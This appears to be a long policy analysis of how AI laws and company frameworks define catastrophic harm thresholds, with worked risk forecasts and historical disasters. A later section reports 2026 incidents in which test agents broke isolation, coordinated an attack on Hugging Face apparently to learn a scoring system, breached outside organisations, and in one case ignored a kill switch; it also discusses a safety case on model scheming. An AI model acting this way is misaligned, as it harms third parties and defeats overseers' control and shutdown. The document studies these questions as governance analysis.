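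As a result, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for two very different amounts of harm. Suppose it reported under this policy that a model's catastrophic risk was very low. A reader who knew only SB 53 might think the model was very unlikely to help kill more than 50 people. But the report could be correct even if the model were fairly likely to do so, as long as it was very unlikely to destabilise the world. A company can reasonably give priority to the worst outcomes, but readers need to know which meaning applies before they compare its reports with the law or with another company's reports.

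The policy does give a historical yardstick for one danger. Its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons refers to weapons that could cause events comparable to Covid-19 or worse. This is easier to picture than a bare number, because most readers lived through the pandemic, but it is less exact than it looks. Governments have reported about 7 million Covid-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. A weapon that could kill 8 million people would be worse than Covid-19 by the first count and about half as bad by the second. It would probably qualify as "comparable" either way, but two assessors could easily use different death tolls when applying the threshold.

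### Why scholars think in millions

Bostrom and Ćirković left the threshold for a global catastrophe vague, somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion in damage. They wrote that a disaster at either upper figure, such as an influenza pandemic, would be a global catastrophe, but a disaster at either lower figure, such as a major earthquake, would not. They saw no need yet for a precise cut-off and did not mean 10 million deaths to be one.

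Forecasters need a threshold because someone has to decide whose prediction was right. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of all people within five years. That is about 800 million deaths, or 16 million times SB 53's casualty threshold.

Scholars choose such large numbers because they want to study dangers to civilisation as a whole. Chin, for instance, treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. A book about threats to the whole world could not cover every bad earthquake. But a legislature that used these definitions would exclude almost every disaster its emergency services might face. An attack that killed 100,000 of California's about 39 million people would fall far short of a threshold of 10 million deaths.

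A low threshold also covers larger disasters, so SB 53 applies to pandemics as well as to smaller attacks, but it does not distinguish between them. A developer could devote most of its risk assessment to a chemical attack that might kill 60 people and one page to a virus that might kill 10 million, without obviously breaking the law. Legislators could address this by adding a second, much higher threshold with stricter duties.

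### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Kasirzadeh objects that nobody has given a clear and rigorous justification for figures like these. She asks whether a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths, 100,000 or more, and whether the damage should be in the hundreds of millions of dollars or the hundreds of billions. She was writing about Anthropic's 2023 policy, a year before SB 53, but her objection applies equally to the law.

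Kasirzadeh sees setting the thresholds as partly a question of power, because whoever chooses the number also helps define the value of human life. She warns that differing standards could lead to international tension. She proposes international working groups, including AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers, to develop and publish reasons for the thresholds. The groups would consider how to value lives in different regions, how to include social disruption and lasting environmental damage, and how often to review the figures.

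Defenders of the current figures can reply that any threshold is partly arbitrary. Nobody can prove that people become fit to vote at 18 rather than 17 and a half, but an election needs a minimum age. Similarly, a working group couldn't prove that 50 casualties is the right threshold and 55 is wrong.

This is a good reply to someone who demands an exact justification, but Kasirzadeh's examples differ by a factor of ten or more, and arguments can settle differences that large. A voting age of 40 would be wrong because it would exclude millions of competent adults. Similarly, a reporting law with a threshold of 10,000 deaths would not cover a model that could contribute to an attack three times as deadly as those of September 11, and most people would want the government to hear about such a model. A threshold of three casualties would be too low, because developers would have to assess how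 their models might contribute to ordinary violent crime, which the police already deal with. These arguments leave a wide range of reasonable thresholds, which includes 50.

Defenders can also point out that a shared threshold is useful whatever its level, because a developer can write one assessment for both California and New York, and officials in the two states can compare the reports they receive. If New York had kept its threshold of 100, companies would have had to work out which of their risks fell between the two states' thresholds.

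But these benefits come from states using the same number, whatever it is. They were a good reason for New York to adopt California's threshold, but not for California to choose 50 in the first place. Agreement also makes a mistake harder to correct, because any state that changed its threshold would lose the advantage of matching the others.

California could answer Kasirzadeh's objection and still keep its figures of 50 people and $1 billion for now, by publishing a page explaining why it chose to keep them and reviewing that explanation every few years. It would be better to do this before a law uses the same figures to determine whether a government may shut down a model.

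### The implied price of a death

Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives a ratio that looks like a price. For SB 53, it is

$1 billion / 50 = $20 million per casualty.

Anthropic's draft bill uses the same two figures. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accuse the bill of letting technology companies "monetise human life".

US agencies put a dollar figure on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists often estimate from the extra wages people accept for riskier work. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of death. On average, the added risk will kill one worker a year, and the group will receive $13.7 million for taking it. The value of a statistical life is then $13.7 million, the figure the US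 Department of Transportation used for 2024. It is based on what people accept for a small added risk of death, not on what they would accept for certain death.

The table compares several pairs of thresholds with that value. The OpenAI row uses the low end of each range (1,000 casualties and $100 billion), so it is only a rough guide.

| Pair of thresholds | Dollars per casualty | Share of $13.7 million |
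|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 50 and $1 billion | $20 million | 146% |
| SB 53 draft of July 2025: 100 and $1 billion | $10 million | 73% |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: 10 million and $10 trillion | $1 million | 7% |
| OpenAI: 1,000 and $100 billion | $100 million | 730% |

At $13.7 million per death, $1 billion equals about 73 deaths. That number falls between the casualty thresholds in California's draft and final versions, so both are fairly close to the official value, though probably by coincidence. Bostrom and Ćirković's ratio is much lower, but their definition covers the whole world, and the value of a statistical life is lower in poorer countries because people there have less money to spend on safety. One of the ethical questions Kasirzadeh wants the working groups to answer is whether a definition of catastrophe should reflect that difference.

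The comparison assumes that all the casualties die. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, and the Department of Transportation values an injury in its "serious" category at 10.5% of a death. An attack with 10 deaths and 41 such injuries would meet the casualty threshold, but its official value would be

(10 + 41 × 0.105) × $13.7 million ≈ $196 million.

Property damage would have to be about five times as large to meet the dollar threshold, so the ratio in SB 53 would be very inconsistent if it were a price.

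The ratio between the two thresholds need not be a price on life. Legislators can decide that killing more than 50 people is enough to make an event catastrophic, and that destroying more than $1 billion of property is also enough, without deciding that the two are equally bad. Similarly, an airline might charge extra for a suitcase that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres in total. Weight and size are separate reasons for the charge, so the limits don't imply that a kilogram is worth nearly seven centimetres.

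A law that really used an exchange rate would let people add the two kinds of harm together. With N casualties and D dollars of damage, the test would be

N / 50 + D / $1 billion > 1.

SB 53 would not count an attack with 40 casualties and $900 million in damage as catastrophic, because it falls below both thresholds. If the law instead added the two harms as fractions of their thresholds, the attack would score 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and easily qualify. The exclusion is arguably a flaw, because the attack seems worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody, which does qualify. But to fix it, a legislature would have to openly choose an exchange rate between casualties and dollars, and it would then be fair to object that the law puts a price on life.

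The two tests can also differ in how easy they are to meet. According to NOAA, the United States had 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that cost at least $1 billion each, and together they killed at least 568 people. Hurricane Helene accounted for 219 of those deaths, so on these figures no more than six of the other 26 disasters could have killed over 50 people. For storms and floods, the $1 billion test is much easier to meet than the 50-death test. For a nerve agent, which kills people and leaves buildings standing, the casualty test would usually be easier to meet. Lawmakers who want to cover several kinds of attack therefore have a reason to include both tests, even if they have no opinion about how many dollars a death is worth.

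## How the thresholds are applied before any harm has happened

A company deciding whether to release a model has to forecast how much the model would raise the chance of a disaster above SB 53's thresholds, because there are no deaths to count yet. The forecast takes several steps, and SB 53 specifies only the first.

### From a harm threshold to a test result

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed a way to connect the steps. AI companies had begun to name the capabilities that would require extra safeguards, but none had a clear limit on the chance of disaster it would accept. The three researchers suggested setting that limit first and working back from it to the capabilities, much as US nuclear regulators use safety goals to decide what to require of power plants. The whole chain has six links:

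1. a harm threshold, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured;
2. a scenario in which a model contributes to that much harm;
3. an estimate of how probable the scenario is;
4. a risk threshold, the highest probability that somebody is willing to accept;
5. a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would push the probability above that limit;
6. a test result that shows whether the model has reached that level.

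Chin describes a very simple scenario in which the hazard is a model that can help with biological weapons, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This is enough detail to show where a safeguard might interrupt the sequence, but not whether the safeguard is needed.

Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to have more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing a given member of the public, and they consider a chance below one in a million broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate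 to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI companies make most decisions with capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them, because tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than estimates of how many people it might help to kill. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Choosing the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to see its results first and then call them acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into stages, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, and having a different assessor evaluate each stage. An assessor who saw only one stage would find it hard to bias the overall estimate in the company's favour, although the company might still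 choose the assessors.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that five groups a year try to make and release a nerve agent, and that all of them would use a new model if its developer released it. Each group has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. One successful attack in ten kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

Without the model, the yearly risk of an attack above the harm threshold is about

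5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200.

With the model it is

5 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.015.

The model therefore adds a risk of one in 100 per year. If the regulator's limit on added risk is one in 1,000, the developer can't release the model without better safeguards.

The same sum, worked backwards, gives the capability threshold. To stay within the limit, the model can raise each group's chance of success by no more than

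0.001 / (5 × 0.1) = 0.002,

which means from 1% to 1.2%.

Developers can't measure such a small difference directly. Even if it were legal to let people try to make nerve agents, a trial would need roughly 43,000 groups with the model and 43,000 without it to detect the change reliably. Developers have to use substitutes, such as questions about why a chemical reaction failed, and ask experts which score would correspond to a 1.2% chance of success. A model might then fail the test because it answered 70% of the questions correctly, a score that is only indirectly related to deaths.

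The forecast is also very sensitive to its inputs:

| Change to one input | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 100 |
| 50 attempts a year instead of 5 | About 1 in 10 |
| One attempt every two years | 1 in 1,000 |
| The model adds 0.2 percentage points instead of 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One success in 100 exceeds 50 casualties, instead of one in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance without the model is 0.1%, and the model triples it | 1 in 1,000 |
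| The chance without the model is 0.1%, and the model adds 2 points | 1 in 100 |

The last two rows differ only in how the experts describe the model's effect. In the original example, "it triples the chance" and "it adds two points" describe the same increase. If somebody revises the estimated chance without the model, the two descriptions give different risks with the model.

In practice, several inputs will be uncertain at once. Suppose experts estimate the number of attempts, the points the model adds and the share of large attacks, and are 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of ten of the true figure. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the added risk per year runs from one in 5,400 to roughly one in two, a factor of about 54 either way. The chance that the true risk is below the limit of one in 1,000 would be about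 17%, so a regulator would have to specify how sure a developer must be that it is under the limit, as well as the limit itself.

The phrase "without the model" is also ambiguous. If a rival has already released a model that gives each group a 2.5% chance of success, the new one adds only half a percentage point, and the added risk drops from one in 100 to one in 400. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect their competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

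### The state of quantitative risk modelling

Researchers have started to base forecasts like this one on evidence. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each part would change if attackers used a model with a given test score.

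Each expert gives a most likely value and a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times. The results show how often the damage exceeds a given amount. Murray and colleagues hope to support claims such as "we are 90% confident that a model scoring above a certain level on a test would cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year." A regulator could compare such a claim with a risk threshold, but it would not match SB 53's dollar test, because the law requires a single incident and yearly damage may come from thousands of small attacks.

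The fullest application so far is to cyberattacks, which happen often enough to leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases its estimates of risk without AI on case studies and intelligence about real attackers. Each risk model had one expert reviewer, and only one scenario went through a Delphi study, a structured process for collecting experts' judgments. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers experimented with language models in place of experts. This is much cheaper, but a language model can't supply data on attacks that nobody has recorded.

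AI risk modeling is still a young field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no agreement on the state of the art. This is a problem for companies in Europe because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on them to use "state of the art" methods.

They criticize most current risk models for treating their inputs as independent, usually without good reason. In the nerve agent example, more groups might try if the AI model were unusually helpful. There could be two equally likely cases. In one, a single group makes an attempt and the AI model adds 0.4 percentage points to its chance of success. In the other, nine groups try and the AI model adds 3.6 points to each group's chance. The averages are still five attempts and two points, but the added risk is 1.64% a year instead of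 1%. A forecaster could include this link by hand, but the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

Estimates of what would happen without AI may also get harder to make. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to find fewer attacks carried out without AI as attackers adopt it for routine work. Incident records often omit whether the attackers used AI.

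Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even afterwards. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in cyber losses is easy to review if losses then stay flat. Large nerve agent attacks are too rare for this kind of check. In the worked example, the chance of ten years without one is about 95% if the developer withholds the model and 86% if it releases the model, so a decade without an attack would give the developer almost no evidence about whether its forecast was right.

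### Frequency-fatality curves

The nuclear industry also had to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities. Engineers knew fairly well how often a pump or a valve fails, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. The people who misuse a model can also change their plans when a safeguard stops them.

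Safety engineers often present their results as a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. Both axes usually use logarithmic scales, so that accidents with ten deaths and 10,000 deaths fit on the same chart.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same diagram. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated chance was above one in 5,000 a year. This is a risk threshold with almost the same harm threshold as SB 53. One way to extend it to other death tolls is the line

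F = 0.01 / N,

which allows an accident with ten times as many deaths only one-tenth as often.

The next table applies this line to an invented chemical plant that could have three kinds of accident. All the frequencies are per 100,000 years.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 10 | 50 | 56 | 100 |
| Fire | 100 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
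| Gas cloud | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At 50 deaths, the plant is well within the limit, because accidents that large happen 6 times in 100,000 years and the limit is 20. But the risk is twice the limit at 2,000 deaths. An inspector who checked only the 50-death point would approve the plant and miss the risk from the gas cloud.

Regulators disagree widely about where to put the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The looser figure comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. A legislature that wanted to borrow a risk threshold for AI could therefore find precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

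F-N curves are also among the more advanced methods that researchers recommend for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks methods from level 1, which only identifies the worst case, to level 5, which produces a family of curves. Each curve gives the probability of different amounts of harm, and the spread between the curves shows how confident the analysts are. SB 53 only requires developers to consider whether harm might pass one point on such a curve.

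### What a single line hides

How much this matters depends on how quickly large disasters become rarer as the death toll rises. In many kinds of disaster, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law. For events that kill more than 50 people, this means that the share with more than x deaths is

P(more than x deaths) = (x / 50)^−α.

The tail exponent α controls how quickly the share shrinks. A low exponent produces a heavy tail, in which enormous events are fairly common.

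Nobody knows the exponent for disasters involving AI, so the two in this table are assumptions.

| Among events with more than 50 deaths | α = 1.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with more than 5,000 deaths | 0.16% | 10% |
| Share with more than 50,000 deaths | 0.006% | 3.2% |
| Average deaths per event | 175 | About 1.3 million |

The formula has no finite average when α = 0.5, so the last figure is calculated with a cap of 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population.

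The distribution of deaths from a chemical attack might have a fairly thin tail, because the chemical can reach only people nearby, while the distribution for a contagious virus could have a much heavier one. Two models could each add a one in 100 yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths, and so look identical under SB 53, even though the expected number of deaths from one is about 7,000 times that from the other.

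*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. In its model, some variable of an AI system, such as the computing power it can use, fluctuates around a tipping point. There is no loss below that point, but above it the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be huge. Under certain assumptions, the losses then approximately follow a power law. The argument uses no data, and the heavy tail comes partly from assuming that the variable itself can become very large, so the paper shows only that heavy tails are possible for AI disasters.

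A single threshold could also lead a developer to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose a model adds a yearly chance of 9 in 1,000 of an attack that kills 60 people, and 1 in 1,000 of a pandemic that kills a million. The developer can afford to do one of two things:

- Better chemical filters would prevent eight of the nine small attacks. The yearly chance of an event above the threshold would fall from 10 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and expected deaths would fall from 1,000.54 a year to 1,000.06.
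- Better biological filters would prevent the pandemic. The chance of an event above the threshold would fall only to 9 in 1,000, but expected deaths would fall to 0.54 a year.

If the developer only wanted to reduce its chance of exceeding 50 deaths, it would choose the chemical filters. SB 53 does not require this reasoning, and a sensible safety team wouldn't use it. But if the developer reported only its chance of exceeding the threshold, the better choice would look worse. Reporting the chances of exceeding 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths would solve much of this problem without changing the legal definition.

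### What companies have written down

Few companies have published any of these probabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Scores ran from 0%, for a criterion the framework did not mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

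One group of criteria covered risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Companies did better at describing the harm they wanted to avoid. Meta scored 75% on this because it listed catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, and xAI scored 50% for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion.

But no company paired an amount of harm with a probability. OpenAI received 10% on that criterion because it gave figures for severe harm, but not the probability of such harm it would accept. Several companies had published harm and capability thresholds without the risk threshold that should connect them. Stelling and colleagues also found no company that documented a process for setting its risk tolerance.

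These scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so a company would get no credit for careful private forecasts and might score well on promises it didn't keep. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the study graded. All six researchers were affiliated with SaferAI, a group that promotes quantitative risk modelling, and they took their criteria from a framework that three of them had helped to write. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third.

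Unless a company publishes a numerical risk limit, nobody outside it can judge whether its capability thresholds are strict enough. A company could reasonably object that a limit of one in 10,000 would be false precision if its estimates might be wrong by a factor of 54. That uncertainty is a good reason not to base release decisions on the number alone, but a weaker reason to have no number. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate, so the risk they would accept could rise along with everyone else's.

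### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend, because it lacked the stealth and awareness of its own situation that this would first require.

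*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and had left it to society to judge which harms qualify. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on an answer, DeepMind has to make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers.

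They therefore chose their own definition, a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Because the figure for deaths is a range, it isn't clear whether an incident with 150 deaths would count. Still, the definition gave them a standard to test the argument against.

The choice of definition affected their conclusions. DeepMind had claimed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Because nobody had to hide anything, the outage is a clear counterexample to DeepMind's claim under a $1 billion threshold, but it probably wouldn't be under a definition that required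 significant harm to humanity. The reviewers' other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below their own threshold.

DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing an argument detailed enough to criticise. But even if the company and its reviewers had agreed on every fact about Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could still have disagreed about whether the model was safe.

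### "Material" risk and the FRONTIER Act's benefit test

Like the companies' frameworks, SB 53 does not specify a probability, so a developer must decide for itself whether an added risk of one in 100 a year is "material". Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely set a risk threshold in words alone. A legislature could keep the word "material" and ask an agency to publish numerical guidance, which the agency could revise as forecasts improved.

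The FRONTIER Act differs for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The U.S. House text would require them to mitigate risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. A licensed verifier would report on this at least every six months.

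Because this test includes magnitude, it does distinguish between 60 deaths and a million. To apply it, however, a verifier would need to know the shape of the tail. Take the model that adds a one in 100 yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths, and suppose that it brings benefits worth $50 billion a year. The bill doesn't specify how to compare deaths with dollars, but a verifier might use the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death. If α is 1.4, the expected cost is

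0.01 × 175 × $13.7 million ≈ $24 million a year,

and the model passes easily. If α is 0.5, the expected cost is about $173 billion a year, and it fails badly. The verifier would have to base the decision on an exponent that nobody has measured.

The benefits are hard to measure too. According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators used figures from aviation to calculate how much benefit should justify one death, treating aviation companies' revenue as a measure of the benefit to society. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and include money that customers would otherwise have paid for a rival's similar model.

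The comparison also seems to include every benefit of the model, from medical research to faster paperwork, but it includes only catastrophic risks. A verifier could therefore ignore a thousand deaths if each came from a separate small incident. And because the test sets no upper limit on risk, a model that is profitable or useful enough could pass with a chance of disaster that regulators would not allow at a chemical plant. A fixed risk threshold would prevent this, and Congress could require a model to satisfy both tests.

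To get a licence, a verifier would propose its own methods for assessing developers, subject to minimum requirements that an official would set. The verifier would have a reason to be lenient because the developer hires it, but it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the standard.

The benefit test does not apply to the bill's emergency orders, so the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without considering what hospitals and businesses would lose.

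## Which real events would cross the thresholds

A nerve agent attack, a series of poisoned letters, a piece of malware and a faulty software update have all caused well-documented harm without the involvement of a frontier AI model. These events help show how bad an event must be to exceed the thresholds, but they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The lower threshold, from SB 53, is 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The higher one, from OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2023 policy, is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

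### Four disasters that involved no AI

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people, the last of whom died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. About 5,500 people went to hospital, most with mild symptoms or none. According to Smithson and Levy's *Ataxia* (2000), hospitals classed 17 patients as critical and 37 as severe.

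Some of the dead were among those 54 patients, so the number of people killed or seriously injured was between 54 and 68, only just above 50. If "serious injury" covered only the critical patients, the total would be 31 at most. If it also covered the 984 patients with moderate symptoms, mainly eye problems, the total would be over 1,000. Whether the attack meets SB 53's casualty test therefore depends on the meaning of "serious injury", which the act doesn't define.

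The anthrax letters of 2001 caused too few casualties to meet the threshold under any definition. Spores posted to news organisations and two US senators made 22 people ill, five of whom died. *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Schmitt and Zacchia, 2012) estimated that cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million, while an FBI document put the total damage at more than $1 billion. Clean-up costs probably count only in part as property damage under SB 53, so the attack probably falls below the dollar threshold too.

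NotPetya was malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017 and made their computers unusable. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of about $10 billion in total damage. No one has publicly linked any deaths to the attack. Much of the $10 billion was lost business, which may not count toward the $1 billion threshold, but NotPetya also wiped data and software, which are intangible property. If those losses made up more than a tenth of the total, the attack crossed the threshold. That seems likely, since the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

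The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 caused several billion dollars in economic loss, but probably less than the $1 billion in property damage needed to cross SB 53's threshold. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. But most of the affected computers worked again once somebody had removed the faulty file. Delta Air Lines reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, none of which was obviously property damage.

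| Event | Killed or seriously injured | Estimated loss | Above SB 53's figures? | Above the companies' figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack | 54 to 68 | No standard estimate | Yes, on casualties | No |
| Anthrax letters | 22 at most | $320 million (clean-up only) to over $1 billion | Probably not | No |
| NotPetya | None known | About $10 billion | Probably, on property | No |
| CrowdStrike outage | None known | $5.4 billion (large US companies only) | Probably not | No |

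None of the four comes near the higher threshold. NotPetya, often described as the most expensive cyberattack in history, would have had to cost 20 times as much to reach $200 billion. The September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, do meet the higher threshold. A company that used only the higher figures would have had no reason to plan for attacks like NotPetya or the one in Tokyo.

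SB 53 also requires the harm to come through a listed pathway. If a frontier model had given Aum Shinrikyo expert help, the Tokyo attack would have fitted the weapons pathway. If Russian officers had directed a model to write and release NotPetya, the attack would probably have fallen outside the list, because people would have overseen it. A prosecutor might argue that the oversight ended once the malware was spreading, since the officers could not control it after that. Neither an honest error in a model's software update nor the airport accident would count as a catastrophe under the law. Of the four events, only Tokyo clearly has an AI equivalent that SB 53 would cover, and it passes the casualty test by as few as four people.

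### Hugging Face and other incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

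METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring system worked.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost track of some of its models. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of them had breached three outside organisations during tests set up wrongly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and somebody had to stop it manually.

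None of these incidents caused casualties, and none appears to have come close to the threshold for property damage. Baker Botts reviewed the incident reports that leading laboratories had disclosed by early November and found no damage over $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Business Today reached the same conclusion about a wider set of incidents, which included criminals using AI for espionage and coding agents that ran destructive commands on companies' data.

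It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to California. The attack caused no injuries or catastrophic harm, so of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, only a model's deception of its developer could apply. The agents' unapproved messages might qualify, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke attacks on computers, and lawyers could easily disagree about whether it was also designed to provoke deception.

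A law without casualty figures can also fail to cover the Hugging Face breach. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill, read literally, might not apply to the event that prompted it.

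### No catastrophic harm, but perhaps a catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack did not cause catastrophic harm, but it may still have revealed a catastrophic risk.

A short record of harmless incidents is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Suppose that models have escaped their developers' control ten times, independently, and that none of the escapes was catastrophic. If each escape had a 26% chance of catastrophe, the probability of ten harmless ones in a row would be

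(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

If each escape had a one in four chance of causing harm, a record of only harmless escapes would be unlikely but far from impossible, so the record can't rule out that risk by the usual 95% standard. Even 100 harmless escapes would only lower the upper limit to about 3%. The true chance may be much lower, but developers would need other evidence to show it.

Some of that evidence from the Hugging Face attack is worrying. Hundreds of agents acted together against a real company, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out that they were its own. If they had been destroying data across many companies, a week would have been more than enough to do serious damage. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours and spread far beyond Ukraine, which shows how much a cyberattack can cost when nobody can contain it.

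However, OpenAI had told the models to look for ways into computer systems, so their behaviour was less surprising than it would have been in a customer's office. The attack also seems to have had a narrow aim. Nobody has shown that the same agents could have caused $1 billion in damage or would have tried to.

The attack revealed a risk that is now foreseeable. A developer might dispute that the risk is also "material", but would struggle to defend leaving such an event out of its next risk assessment.

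Aum Shinrikyo's history shows why smaller events deserve attention. In June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack, the group released sarin in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and making hundreds ill. For months, the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. With only eight deaths, the attack might not have exceeded SB 53's casualty threshold, but it was the best warning that somebody in Japan could make a nerve agent and was willing to use it.

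### The AEGIS Act dispute

The difference between harm and risk became a political issue in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and several possible titles, including the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety Act (AEGIS Act). The draft does not mention Anthropic, but the company confirmed circulating it.

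Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days. An evaluator that found an imminent risk above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

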